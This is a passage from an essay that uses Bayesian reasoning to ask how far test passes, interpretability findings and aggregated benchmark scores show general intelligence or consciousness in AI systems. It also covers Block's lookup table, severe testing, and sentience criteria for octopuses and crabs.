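Erika Johnson, who described the article for the authors' university, explains that the evidence for the fifth premise comes in three increasingly demanding tiers. The first, the Turing-test level, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier covers gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever make. The article claims only that current models reach the first two tiers. For the first tier, Johnson cites a March 2025 study in which judges identified the language model GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, much more often than they identified actual humans as human.

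Several critics dispute the first premise. In the Daily Nous discussion, Daniel Story thinks the definition shifts. The article starts from what humans can do, but later calls it anthropocentric to require a body, because we would call a disembodied alien intelligent. Story says such an alien might well be intelligent, but it couldn't do the human tasks that involve movement, so it wouldn't meet the definition. *Turing cycles* objects that human-level intelligence is a loose collection of related abilities, so the answer to the article's question is yes in one sense and no in another.

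These complaints matter for any calculation, because applying Bayes's theorem requires a hypothesis whose meaning stays the same throughout. "General intelligence" could mean the ability to do most of what people do, or something in a system that explains that ability. The second reading is more natural when people say that a model passes tests because it is intelligent, and it requires more care with probabilities.

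### Ten independent passes

Suppose a system with the property passes each of ten tests with probability 0.9, and a system without it passes each with probability 0.3. The prior probability of the property is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9.

Two tests are *conditionally independent* if, once we know whether the system has the property, the result of one tells us nothing more about the result of the other. We can then multiply the probabilities:

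P(ten passes | property) = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349

P(ten passes | no property) = 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000059

likelihood ratio = (0.9 / 0.3)¹⁰ = 3¹⁰ = 59,049

new odds = 1/9 × 59,049 = 6,561

Odds of 6,561 to 1 are a probability of about 99.98%. Each pass is fairly weak evidence, since a likelihood ratio of 3 raises a probability of 10% only to 25%, but ten passes together are very strong evidence. Someone who started at one in a million would reach about 6% after ten passes and 99.97% after twenty. If the passes were independent, enough of them would convince anyone who did not consider the property impossible.

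### One shortcut that explains every pass

Now suppose that a system without the property has a 10% chance of having a shortcut, such as exposure to the answers in training, and that the shortcut also gives it a 0.9 probability of passing each test. This shortcut is a *shared alternative explanation*, one cause other than the property that would produce many of the passes together. Passes by a system without the property are then no longer independent, because each one makes it more likely that the system has the shortcut and will pass the next test too.

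The effect is easiest to see in an imagined group of 1,000 systems.

| | Number of systems | Chance of passing all ten tests | Expected number that pass all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the property | 100 | 0.349 | 34.9 |
| Have only the shortcut | 90 | 0.349 | 31.4 |
| Have neither | 810 | 0.0000059 | 0.005 |

About 66 systems pass everything, and 35 of them have the property, which is 53%. The likelihood ratio gives the same answer:

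P(ten passes | no property) = 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.03487

likelihood ratio ≈ 0.34868 / 0.03487 ≈ 10

new odds ≈ 1/9 × 10 ≈ 1.11, or about 53%

For n tests, dividing the top and bottom of the ratio by 0.9ⁿ gives

likelihood ratio = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)ⁿ).

As n grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and the ratio approaches 1/0.1 = 10, which it can never exceed.

| Passes in a row | Probability of the property, no shortcut | Probability of the property, 10% chance of a shortcut |
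|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 22% |
| 2 | 50% | 36% |
| 3 | 75% | 45% |
| 5 | 96% | 52% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 53% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 53% |

The first few passes raise the probability of the property because they rule out systems with neither the property nor the shortcut. After that, almost every system still passing has one or the other, and both kinds pass further tests equally often, so more passes barely raise the probability.

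In general, if a system without the property has probability s of having a shortcut that works as well as the property does, no number of passes can give a likelihood ratio above 1/s. The odds can never exceed

P(property) / P(shortcut without the property),

which here is 0.10/0.09. Anyone who claims near-certainty from many passes is therefore committed to thinking that such a shortcut was very improbable to begin with.

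An evaluator who checked the tests one at a time could easily miss the problem, because the shortcut raises the pass rate of systems without the property only from 30% to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 36% on any one test. This lowers the likelihood ratio for a single pass from 3 to 2.5. To detect the problem, she would have to check how often the same systems pass several tests.

The ceiling is strict only when systems using the shortcut pass as often as systems with the property. If shortcut systems passed each test with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9, ten passes would give a ratio of about 32 and a probability of 78%, and further passes would keep raising that probability, though slowly.

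### What we know about how a system was made

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, made the best-known objection to the *Nature* article in a comment that appeared on Daily Nous and again on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*. He agrees that we judge other people partly by what they do, but says we also know that they are using ordinary human brains and aren't looking up the answers on a phone. He compares this to recognising real fruit in a grocery store, where a quick look is normally enough. It would no longer be enough if we learned that people had spent a lot of time making imitation fruit and that we might be looking at some, even though the apples would look the same as before.

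In the calculation, this is a claim about s. Suppose that only one person in 1,000 without the property would have a shortcut good enough for all ten tests. Ten passes would then give a ratio of about 983. With the same 10% prior, the probability of having the property would be 99% for this person, compared with 53% for the machine with identical scores. The prior for a person is also much higher than 10%, which makes the difference larger.

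So someone can apply the same standard to people and machines, as the fourth premise requires, and reach different conclusions from the same results. This is not anthropocentric bias if shortcuts are more common in machines. We also credit people with general intelligence on weaker test results than language models have produced, because with people we rely on much more than tests.

In 1950, Alan Turing defended the comparison with people against the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that a machine must write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that we can't verify such states in other people either. Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, replies that this treats two very different situations as the same. When someone says she is in pain, we know that she has a nervous system that carries signals of injury, that she learned the word "pain" by being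 hurt, and that she shares our evolutionary history. Each of these facts supports the inference from what she says to what she feels, and we have none of them for a machine.

The comparison with imitation fruit suits tests of conversation better than tests of problem-solving. Training on human writing would make a model's conversation resemble a person's whether or not the model had anything like understanding, much as a wax apple resembles an apple. But a wax apple can't be eaten, whereas a correct solution to a new problem is correct however the model found it. Anyone who attributes the solution to a shortcut should say what the shortcut is and why it would work on problems the model hadn't seen.

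Maudlin's position is stronger than the calculation requires. When another commenter asked whether any performance could convince him by itself, he said no and gave a lookup table as his reason.

### Block's lookup table

The table comes from Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block defends what he calls psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation even though only one of them behaves intelligently. His example is Blockhead, the machine from the first section that looks up its replies.

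Such a machine has the perfect shortcut, because it passes any conversational test a person would pass. If it were the only alternative to intelligence, s would be the probability that the system being tested is such a table, which is effectively zero for any real system. Even if a judge had only 1,000 reasonable things to say at each of 20 turns, the table would have to cover 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ conversations, more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

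Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, argues that any machine we could actually build to pass a rigorous Turing test must be doing something more interesting than lookup. The language model Llama 3.1 70B, for example, takes up about 140 gigabytes. Its training text came to somewhere between 4 and 15 terabytes, roughly 30 to 100 times as much, so the model can't have stored it all. Gilestro acknowledges that a model can still memorise particular test questions or well-known passages. He also notes that exploiting regularities in text doesn't show understanding, since a program that compresses files does the same without understanding any of it.

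Maudlin thinks the size of the table doesn't matter, because Block's argument is about what intelligence is. He is right, but we can't infer from the argument how probable a shortcut is in an actual model. Maudlin also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce mostly good output without being larger than the visible universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which the *Nature* article disputes.

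In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that Block's machine isn't intelligent, but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, not the nature of its internal processes. He compares the machine to a man who woos someone by reciting poetry that a friend whispers to him. The man's side of the conversation isn't really his, and likewise the machine only gives answers that its programmers chose in advance. This may rescue a behaviourist definition of intelligence, provided that being told what to say counts as a fact about behaviour. But it doesn't help an evaluator who has only the transcript, because she can't tell from it whether the answers were chosen in advance.

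A language model could also pass by combining memorised answers with learned rules that happen to work on the kinds of question people put in tests. This mixture lies between lookup and reasoning, and it is a more realistic alternative to reasoning than a lookup table. Nobody knows in general how probable such a mixture is, and the highest odds of reasoning that passes can support depend on that probability.

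### Combining behaviour with construction

Gilestro proposes a Bayesian version of Turing's test that uses evidence about both behaviour and mechanism. The original test deliberately ignores how a machine works, which was reasonable in 1950, when nobody could predict what intelligent machines would be like. Gilestro thinks this now lets people use facts about mechanism selectively, ignoring them when a machine performs well and bringing them up when they want to deny that it is intelligent. In his version, behaviour supplies the likelihood, and the prior comes from the system's architecture and training, what researchers have found inside it, what happens when they intervene on its internal states, and the characteristic ways it fails.

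This improves on counting passes, but facts about mechanism have to enter the calculation in more than one place. Learning how a model was trained may change an evaluator's estimate of how probable intelligence is and, separately, her estimate of how probable a shortcut is. With s at 10%, raising the prior for intelligence from 10% to 30% raises the probability of intelligence after ten passes from 53% to 81%. Keeping the prior at 10% and lowering s to 1% raises it to 92%. The evaluator therefore needs prior probabilities for three possibilities: intelligence, a shortcut without it, and neither.

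Gilestro asks the reader to imagine finding the same language model on an extraterrestrial probe, with no record of how it was built. He expects that many people would judge it more intelligent than the actual model. Maudlin says something similar about a silicon-based alien, which would presumably have evolved rather than been engineered. Maudlin considers this difference in judgement a proper use of the evidence. Gilestro grants that construction history is evidence, but asks how much it can still count once there is a great deal of behavioural and internal evidence.

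His main complaint is about sceptics whom no evidence could move. Under the formula, ten passes leave the probability unchanged only if the likelihood ratio is 1, which requires s to be 1. A person who says that passes count for nothing must therefore believe that every system without intelligence would have a shortcut that works on all the tests. That is an extraordinary claim, and very few people who dismiss test results have argued for it.

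Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in eighteenth-century Boston. Many people refused to believe she had written her accomplished poems. Eighteen prominent men examined her and signed a statement that she had. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". The examiners had tested and rejected a specific alternative, that someone else wrote the poems. Jefferson offered no other testable alternative. Gilestro stresses that the parallel with language models is only in the form of the reasoning, and that the moral situations are not comparable.

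He asks sceptics to say in advance what measurable result would change their minds, and to accept the same result as evidence in a person or an animal. The request is fair, but it applies equally to enthusiasts, who should say which failures would lower their confidence, because passes can be evidence for a property only if failures are evidence against it.

### Choosing the next test

If ten passes have left the probability at 53%, an eleventh test of the same kind is hardly worth running. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, calls a test of a claim *severe* if the claim would very probably have failed it had the claim been false. Her idea applies well here, even though she judges a test by its ability to detect particular errors and, unlike the calculation here, doesn't use prior probabilities for claims. The eleventh test isn't severe against the error that matters, because a system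 with only the shortcut would pass it 90% of the time.

Suppose the evaluator instead designs a test that systems with the property still pass 90% of the time, but systems with only the shortcut pass 10% of the time. One such test provides more evidence than a hundred of the old kind. Starting from 53%, a pass (likelihood ratio 9) raises the probability to 91%, and a failure (likelihood ratio 1/9) lowers it to 11%.

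Gilestro describes an experiment in which Olli Loukola and colleagues let bumblebees watch a trained bee roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. The observers learned to do it too, but they might only have been copying. The trained bee had always rolled a ball that started further from the target, whereas the observers, when alone, rolled the nearest one. A bee that only copied movements would have chosen the ball it had seen moved, so this result is evidence against copying that no number of repetitions with the same ball could have provided.

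The *Nature* argument orders its tiers by difficulty for people, with Olympiad problems above everyday conversation, but a harder test isn't necessarily a more severe one. If 30% of systems with a property pass a hard test and 10% of those without it do, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3, the same as on the easy tests in the calculation. Moving up a tier strengthens the case only to the extent that shortcuts stop working. That is plausible for new mathematical problems, but less so for doctoral-level questions whose answers follow from textbooks in the training data, even if few people could answer them.

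Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, uses Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation, in which an ordinary person chats with a system and doesn't notice or care that it isn't human, and aggressive probing, in which an expert looks for features of intelligence that the system might lack. Rapaport suggests asking whether a machine has consistently passed many Turing tests with many judges, rather than whether it has passed the Turing test. Extra judges add little evidence if they are all friendly. Aggressive probing can also mislead, because Rapaport's expert compares the system with an ideally intelligent human. Many real people wouldn't meet that standard, and a test that people with a property often fail is a poor way to find that property in a machine.

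The philosopher Brian Leiter's objection on Leiter Reports shows how hard it is to tell which property a test is severe for. Judges write opinions that give only legal reasons, but according to Leiter some of their decisions rest on policy or political preferences that they never mention. He reports that language models, which learn from the opinions, decide cases more like law students than judges. A test on such cases would be severe for "understands how courts decide", because it would be good at separating systems that know this from systems that have learned how judges write. Another commenter replied that the failure shows ignorance and not a lack of intelligence. The reply is a good one, since an intelligent person who had read only the opinions would presumably make the same mistakes, so the test is not severe for "is intelligent".

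### Why varied tests usually help

An evaluator who doesn't know which shortcut a system might be using can't design a test to rule it out, but she can vary the tests so that no single shortcut is likely to work on all of them. According to what philosophers call the *variety-of-evidence thesis*, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly.

Suppose five of the ten tests are open to one shortcut and the other five to a different one. Each shortcut has a 10% chance of being present when the property is absent, and having one makes the other no more likely. Five passes in one group have a likelihood ratio of

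1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)⁵) ≈ 9.64.

Passing both groups of tests gives a likelihood ratio of 9.64² ≈ 93, which raises a prior probability of 10% to 91%. Passing ten tests open to the same shortcut raised it to only 53%.

The tests have to vary in what could explain a pass. Exams in law, medicine and physics cover very different subjects, but if a model could have read all three in training, it could have passed each by recalling the answers. Two versions of one arithmetic problem, one familiar and one with numbers that nobody is likely to have written down before, might vary more in this respect.

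Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed that the thesis has exceptions when we doubt the test itself. Imagine an automated grader that has only a 10% chance of being reliable. A reliable grader always recognises whether a system has the property. An unreliable one passes systems at random, 20% of the time, whatever they are like. The evaluator can have one grader assess a system twice, or use two graders of this kind once each. Two passes from the same grader have a likelihood ratio of

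(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2²) / (0.9 × 0.2²) = 0.136 / 0.036 ≈ 3.8.

One pass from each of two graders has a ratio of

((0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2))² = (0.28 / 0.18)² ≈ 2.4.

The repeated test is the stronger evidence here. An unreliable grader would rarely pass the same system twice, so the second pass makes it more likely that the grader is reliable. In this model, if ρ is the chance that a grader is reliable and a is how often an unreliable one gives a pass, two graders are better exactly when

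(1 − ρ) × (1 − a) < 1/2.

With ρ = 0.1 and a = 0.2, the left side is 0.72, so one grader is better. But whenever an unreliable grader passes systems more than half the time, 1 − a is below 1/2 and using different graders is better, whatever ρ is. A shortcut produces passes very often, so the exception justifies repeating a test whose results might be random noise, but not one that a model may be able to pass with a shortcut.

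### What evidence from inside a system adds

When no known behavioural test separates two explanations, evaluators can look for evidence inside the system. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, can show what information a model encodes and how the model computes and uses it. The book raises the question of whether passing a false-belief test shows an understanding of other minds. In such a test, someone puts an object in one place, another person moves it while she is away, and the test-taker has to say where she will look for it. Models pass such tests, but the book notes that small changes often cause them to answer wrongly. It would help to know whether a model tracks where the character thinks the object is, separately from where it really is.

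Suppose researchers can detect the expected internal workings in 60% of systems with the property and in 5% of systems with only the shortcut. Starting from 53% after ten passes, finding those workings has a ratio of 0.60/0.05, or 12, and raises the probability to 93%. Failing to find them after looking has a ratio of 0.40/0.95 and lowers it to about 32%. The increase is large because researchers would detect the workings in only 5% of systems with the shortcut alone, a rate that more passes on the old tests couldn't have changed.

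Some older work on small networks gives an example of such findings. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied networks that had learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. According to Gilestro, they found that the networks used a small trigonometric algorithm instead of a stored table, and they followed the change from memorising to calculating during training. They could thus observe something close to the difference between Block's machine and a machine that works out its answers.

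In another experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They recovered the state of the board using a *probe*, a second, much simpler model that estimates some quantity from the first one's internal activity. The Othello model had therefore learned more than which moves tend to follow which. Gilestro grants that a sceptic can accept this and still say that tracking the board only helps with prediction and does not amount to understanding.

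A probe can also find information that a model never uses. Researchers get better evidence from interventions, in which they change something inside the system and observe the effect on its behaviour. Cameron Buckner, a philosopher who works on neural networks, gives an example on Daily Nous from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. When its developers switched off its search through future moves, it had to choose by pattern recognition alone, and it still played at the level of a skilled human. Search therefore could not explain all of its success.

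To interpret internal evidence, researchers must know what to look for. A mathematician can write down a few possible algorithms for modular arithmetic, but nobody has a comparable list for general intelligence. Maudlin's standard, that a system should work in a way appropriately similar to ours, is hard to apply because, as he says, we don't understand how our own intelligence works. For now, internal evidence is better for ruling out a particular shortcut than for confirming intelligence as a whole.

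### Whether behaviour can be enough

Konigsberg thinks AI evaluation needs a change like the one that began in psychology in the late 1950s, when psychologists stopped treating behaviour as the only respectable evidence and began to study internal processes again. He still regards behaviour as indispensable, but argues that it can't by itself support claims that a system reasons or understands, because these are claims about how the system produces its answers. Millière, in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, also sees hard limits to what we can learn about intelligence from behaviour, and wants researchers to uncover mechanisms instead of chasing high scores. He connects the problem with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. When developers aim at a set of tests, a model is more likely to have a shortcut for precisely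 those tests.

Voudouris and colleagues take the other side. As described in the second section, they treat capabilities as patterns in how a system's behaviour changes with its situation. If a capability is only a disposition to succeed at a kind of task, an evaluator can measure it without looking inside the system, and a "shortcut" that works on every task of that kind is one way of having the capability. On this view, Block's table would have the capability to converse, whatever else it lacked.

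Konigsberg is right about reasoning if "reasoning" means a process. Behaviour can then make it more probable that a system reasons, sometimes much more, but two systems with the same behaviour could still differ in whether they reason. His point doesn't extend to every claim about what a system can do. A company that wants to know whether a model will answer customers' questions correctly doesn't need to know how the model does so, if the test questions are a fair sample of the ones customers will ask. When those questions change, the company starts to need some knowledge of the mechanism.

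The *Nature* article starts from a definition in terms of ability, so its argument depends less on ruling out Block's table than on showing that models can do almost all human cognitive tasks, including untested ones. Suppose "almost all" means 95%. If evaluators could draw tasks at random from the full range, 59 passes in a row would make the case quite strong, since a system that could do only 95% of the tasks would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 59. But nobody has a list of all human cognitive tasks to draw from. Olympiad problems and doctoral-level questions are a small and unusual part of that range, and evaluators tend to choose tasks that they can put into text and score.

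## Counting and averaging test results

An evaluator can use Bayes's theorem to combine any set of test results if she knows how often systems with and without the property would pass each test. Evaluators rarely know this, so they use simpler rules. They count the passes, average the scores or go by the worst score.

### When a count is enough

Suppose that systems with a property pass each of eight tests 90% of the time, and systems without it pass each one 30% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3, or 3, and a failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.7, or 1/7. If the tests are conditionally independent, a system that passes k of them has

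new odds = prior odds × 3ᵏ × (1/7)⁸⁻ᵏ.

If the odds are even to begin with, the probability that a system has the property is 3% if it passes four tests, 41% if it passes five and 94% if it passes six. Which tests it passes makes no difference. A rule that attributes the property to any system that passes at least six tests therefore selects exactly the systems for which the probability is above 90%.

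The count works here because every pass is worth the same, whichever test it comes from and however many others the system has passed. That requires equal likelihood ratios and conditional independence. When one shortcut could explain many passes, later passes are worth less than earlier ones. When the tests are independent but differ in strength, the evaluator should give each pass a weight,

wᵢ = log(aᵢ / bᵢ),

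and add up the weights. Here aᵢ is the likelihood ratio of a pass on test i and bᵢ is the likelihood ratio of a failure. For each of the eight tests above, a/b is 3 divided by 1/7, or 21. For a test that 60% of systems with the property pass and 50% of the others do, a/b is 1.2/0.8, or 1.5. Since log 21 is about 7.5 times log 1.5, one pass on the stronger test is worth between seven and eight on the weaker one, but a plain count treats them as equal.

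### Sentience in octopuses and crabs

Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, used a count of criteria met to advise the UK government on which invertebrates can have feelings such as pain. They drew on more than 300 scientific studies and graded their confidence, from none to very high, that each group of animals met each of eight criteria. "High" means they were convinced but some reasonable doubt remained. "Low" means the evidence was thin, not that the animals probably failed the criterion.

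| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receptors for harmful stimuli (nociceptors) | Very high | High |
| 2. Brain regions that integrate information from different senses | Very high | Very high |
| 3. Nerve pathways from the receptors to those regions | High | Low |
| 4. Reactions to harm that painkillers or the animal's own neurotransmitters change | High | Very high |
| 5. Trade-offs between avoiding harm and gaining a reward | Medium | Low |
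| 6. Flexible self-protection, such as tending a wound | Very high | Very high |
| 7. Learning to associate harm with other things, or new ways to avoid it | Very high | High |
| 8. Valuing painkillers when injured | High | Very low |

A criterion counts towards the total only if confidence that the animals meet it is high or very high. Meeting seven or eight criteria counts as "very strong" evidence of sentience, five or six as "strong", three or four as "substantial" and two as "some". With one or none, sentience is "unknown or unlikely". Octopuses met seven criteria and true crabs five. Birch and colleagues recommended that UK welfare law treat all cephalopods and decapods as sentient, including the less-studied species. According to LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021), the government then extended its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill to both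 groups.

The criteria differ in strength. Birch and colleagues consider the eighth compelling on its own, whereas an animal without feelings could easily meet the first. Suppose, with invented figures, that having nociceptors has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, an integrative brain 1.5, associative learning 2 and valuing painkillers 10. An animal known to have the first three has a combined ratio of 3.6 and "substantial" evidence. An animal known only to value painkillers has a ratio of 10 but falls in the "unknown or unlikely" band because it is known to meet only one criterion. Birch and colleagues decided against numerical weights because they would be partly arbitrary, but a plain count gives every criterion a weight of one, which is no less arbitrary. Their better defence is that they offer the scheme as a rule of thumb and ask users to look at the details of each case.

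The criteria aren't independent either. In her foreword to the review, the psychologist Nicola Clayton wonders whether criteria 4 and 8 go together, since both concern painkillers. The overlap among the first three is greater. Criterion 3 requires nerve pathways from nociceptors to integrative brain regions, so any animal that meets it also meets criteria 1 and 2, which require the nociceptors and the brain regions themselves. Such an animal reaches "substantial" evidence on anatomy alone. Squid met criteria 1, 2, 3 and 7, so their count of four reflects only two separate findings.

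A low count can also mean that little research has been done. Penaeid shrimps met one criterion, but scientists have barely studied them. By Bayes's theorem, a missing result leaves the odds of sentience unchanged and a failure lowers them, but neither adds to a count. Birch and colleagues address this difference in their written interpretation of the counts. They conclude that sentience is unlikely only when good research has shown the other indicators to be absent, and they never had high confidence that any of these animals failed a criterion.

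### Indicators of consciousness in AI systems

Language models can't tend a wound, but they can write convincingly about pain because people have written about it. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues therefore proposed indicators of consciousness that concern how an AI system works. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) explains that they derived fourteen indicators from five scientific approaches to consciousness. They took it as a working assumption that consciousness depends on carrying out the right computations, whatever the material. One of the five approaches is global workspace theory, according to which specialised parts of the mind compete for a workspace of limited capacity, whose contents become available to all of them.

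According to *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), Butlin and his colleagues found no existing system with more than a few of the indicators. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that they concluded no current system was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building systems with many of the indicators. They treated each indicator as making consciousness more likely, and did not specify how many a system would need to count as conscious.

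A minimum number of indicators would be a poor test for consciousness, because the indicators come from rival theories. Suppose one theory requires four indicators together. A system with all four satisfies that theory completely, whereas a system with one indicator from each of four theories has the same count but may satisfy none of them. Someone who thinks the first theory has a 25% chance of being true should take the possibility that the first system is conscious much more seriously.

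Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built a model that estimates the probability that an AI system is conscious, and published the findings in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026). The model has more than 200 indicators and 13 "stances", which are views about what consciousness is and what counts as evidence of it. It updates a prior probability on the indicators under each stance, then combines the results across stances. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports that the evidence counted against consciousness in language models from 2024, but not decisively. Stances that emphasise cognition gave higher probabilities, and those that emphasise biology gave much lower ones.

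This avoids treating every indicator alike, but the overall figure then depends on how much weight each stance gets. If one stance gives a probability of 30% and a more sceptical one gives 1%, equal weights produce 15.5%. Giving the sceptical stance nine times as much weight produces 3.9% from the same indicators. The separate results are more informative than the total because they show which disagreement matters most.

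Estimating the likelihood ratios is a harder problem. Doctors can estimate how informative a medical test is by giving it to patients whose condition they already know. *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness* (2026) points out that nobody has a set of AI systems known independently to be conscious or not. Researchers have to take indicators from theories developed and tested mainly on people and animals, and assume that the indicators mean the same in a machine. Birch and colleagues had at least rough reference points, since laboratory rats meet all eight of their criteria and sea anemones don't convincingly meet any. Without similar cases among AI systems, adding indicators makes an assessment more thorough but doesn't show that its probabilities are accurate.

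### Tea at 62.5%

A benchmark score is usually also a count, divided by the number of questions. To show the problem with treating such a score as a measurement, Voudouris and colleagues imagine people who want to measure the temperature of a cup of tea but have no theory of how heat makes things expand. These people dip eight things into the tea, including marked glass tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and their own hands. They record whether each liquid passes its mark, whether the chocolate melts and who flinches. Five of the eight results are positive, so they report the tea's temperature as 62.5%.

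The figure has some use, since hotter tea would produce more positive results, and anyone who used the same eight indicators on two cups could probably tell which was hotter. But it also depends on which indicators people happened to have in the kitchen. If the chocolate melted, testing two more pieces would have raised the figure to 70%, even though the tea was no hotter. Similarly, adding easy questions to a mathematics benchmark raises every model's score without making any model better at mathematics.

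The same results would be more useful if the people knew the temperature at which each indicator responds. If chocolate melts at about 34°C and one of the liquids reaches its mark at 70°C, then tea that melts the chocolate but leaves the liquid below its mark is between about 34°C and 70°C. Averaging the results discards that information, and so does a benchmark score that ignores how demanding each question is.

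### Ten domains and one score

Averaging across different abilities raises another difficulty. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains based on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the account of human abilities that Freiesleben also starts from. Each domain is worth up to 10 points out of a total of 100.

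| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are old now, so the totals don't describe current systems. The scores for individual abilities are more interesting than the totals anyway. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

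Weighting the domains equally has odd consequences, even though it sounds neutral. Speed consists of ten narrow abilities and general knowledge of five, so moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately is worth 1 point and all of history is worth 2. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the psychological theory fixes the domains but leaves the weights and the method of combination to whoever applies it. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

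Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage gets 9 points from the two domains, the same as one with 90% on knowledge and 0% on speed. He thinks a system that can't retain anything new lacks something essential to general intelligence, but a slow one doesn't. Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept the point about averages. They warn that a system with no memory storage could score 90% overall and still be severely limited by a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile.

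Whether memory is essential to intelligence is less clear. People with severe amnesia can't store new memories, but few would say they have stopped being intelligent. If general intelligence is a cluster concept, no single domain is necessary for it, so a score of zero in one domain shouldn't rule it out. A zero in memory matters more when deciding whether to use a system for a month of work than when deciding whether to call it intelligent.

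### When strengths make up for weaknesses

An average is a *compensatory rule*, because strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Under a *weakest-link rule*, the lowest score is the overall score. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, connects the two with a single formula. For n scores s₁ to sₙ,

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum score. Lower values of p therefore penalise uneven profiles more.

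A system that scores 0.6 in all ten domains has the same arithmetic mean as one that scores 1 in six domains and 0 in four. A third system, which scores 0.65 in nine domains and 0.15 in one, also has an arithmetic mean of 0.6, but its geometric mean is about 0.56 and its minimum is 0.15.

| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
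| Six at 1, four at 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine at 0.65, one at 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The right summary depends on how the work uses the abilities. We can treat each score as the system's chance of success at a task that needs that ability. If every job needs just one of the ten abilities, and all ten are needed equally often, the chance of success on a random job is the arithmetic mean, which is 60% for all three systems. A manager who knows the profiles would still prefer the system with six perfect scores, because she can give it only the jobs it always does well.

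If every job instead has ten steps, one for each ability, and a single mistake ruins it, the chance of success is the product of the scores, provided mistakes at different steps are independent. The even system succeeds 0.6¹⁰ of the time, or about 0.6%, and the one with four zeros never succeeds. The geometric mean ranks systems in the same order as this product. The minimum is the right figure for a guarantee, such as "at least this reliable in every domain", or for work in which the worst ability limits the result however good the others are. For some dangers, the maximum is more relevant than any of these, because a system that could cause the same harm in several ways needs to be good at only one of them.

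Fourati applied the formula to the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5's total fell from 58%, one point above the figure Hendrycks and colleagues give, to 16% with the geometric mean and to 0% with p = −1. A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so the 16% appears only because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. With a number a hundred times larger, the result would be about 25%.

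He prefers to average the scores over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. He considers these figures more realistic because they are closer to the models' scores on hard reasoning benchmarks, such as the roughly 18% that a version of GPT-5 got on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, because percentages on two different tests have no common unit, and a benchmark with harder puzzles would have supported a lower figure. His claim that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain is about what the term should mean, so benchmark scores can't support it.

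Hendrycks and colleagues give an example in which one ability partly makes up for the lack of another. Users of models that can't store memories often put everything relevant, such as an entire codebase, into the text that the model processes at once, so that a large working memory substitutes for the missing storage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information. The lack of storage may therefore hardly matter for an afternoon's work but be decisive over a month.

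Weakest-link scores also need more careful measurement. Suppose a system's true success rate is 60% in all ten domains, and an evaluator asks 25 questions in each. Chance alone will make some results lower than others. The lowest of the ten will be about 45% on average, which the evaluator could mistake for a real weakness in that domain.

### Comparing the rules on workplace tasks

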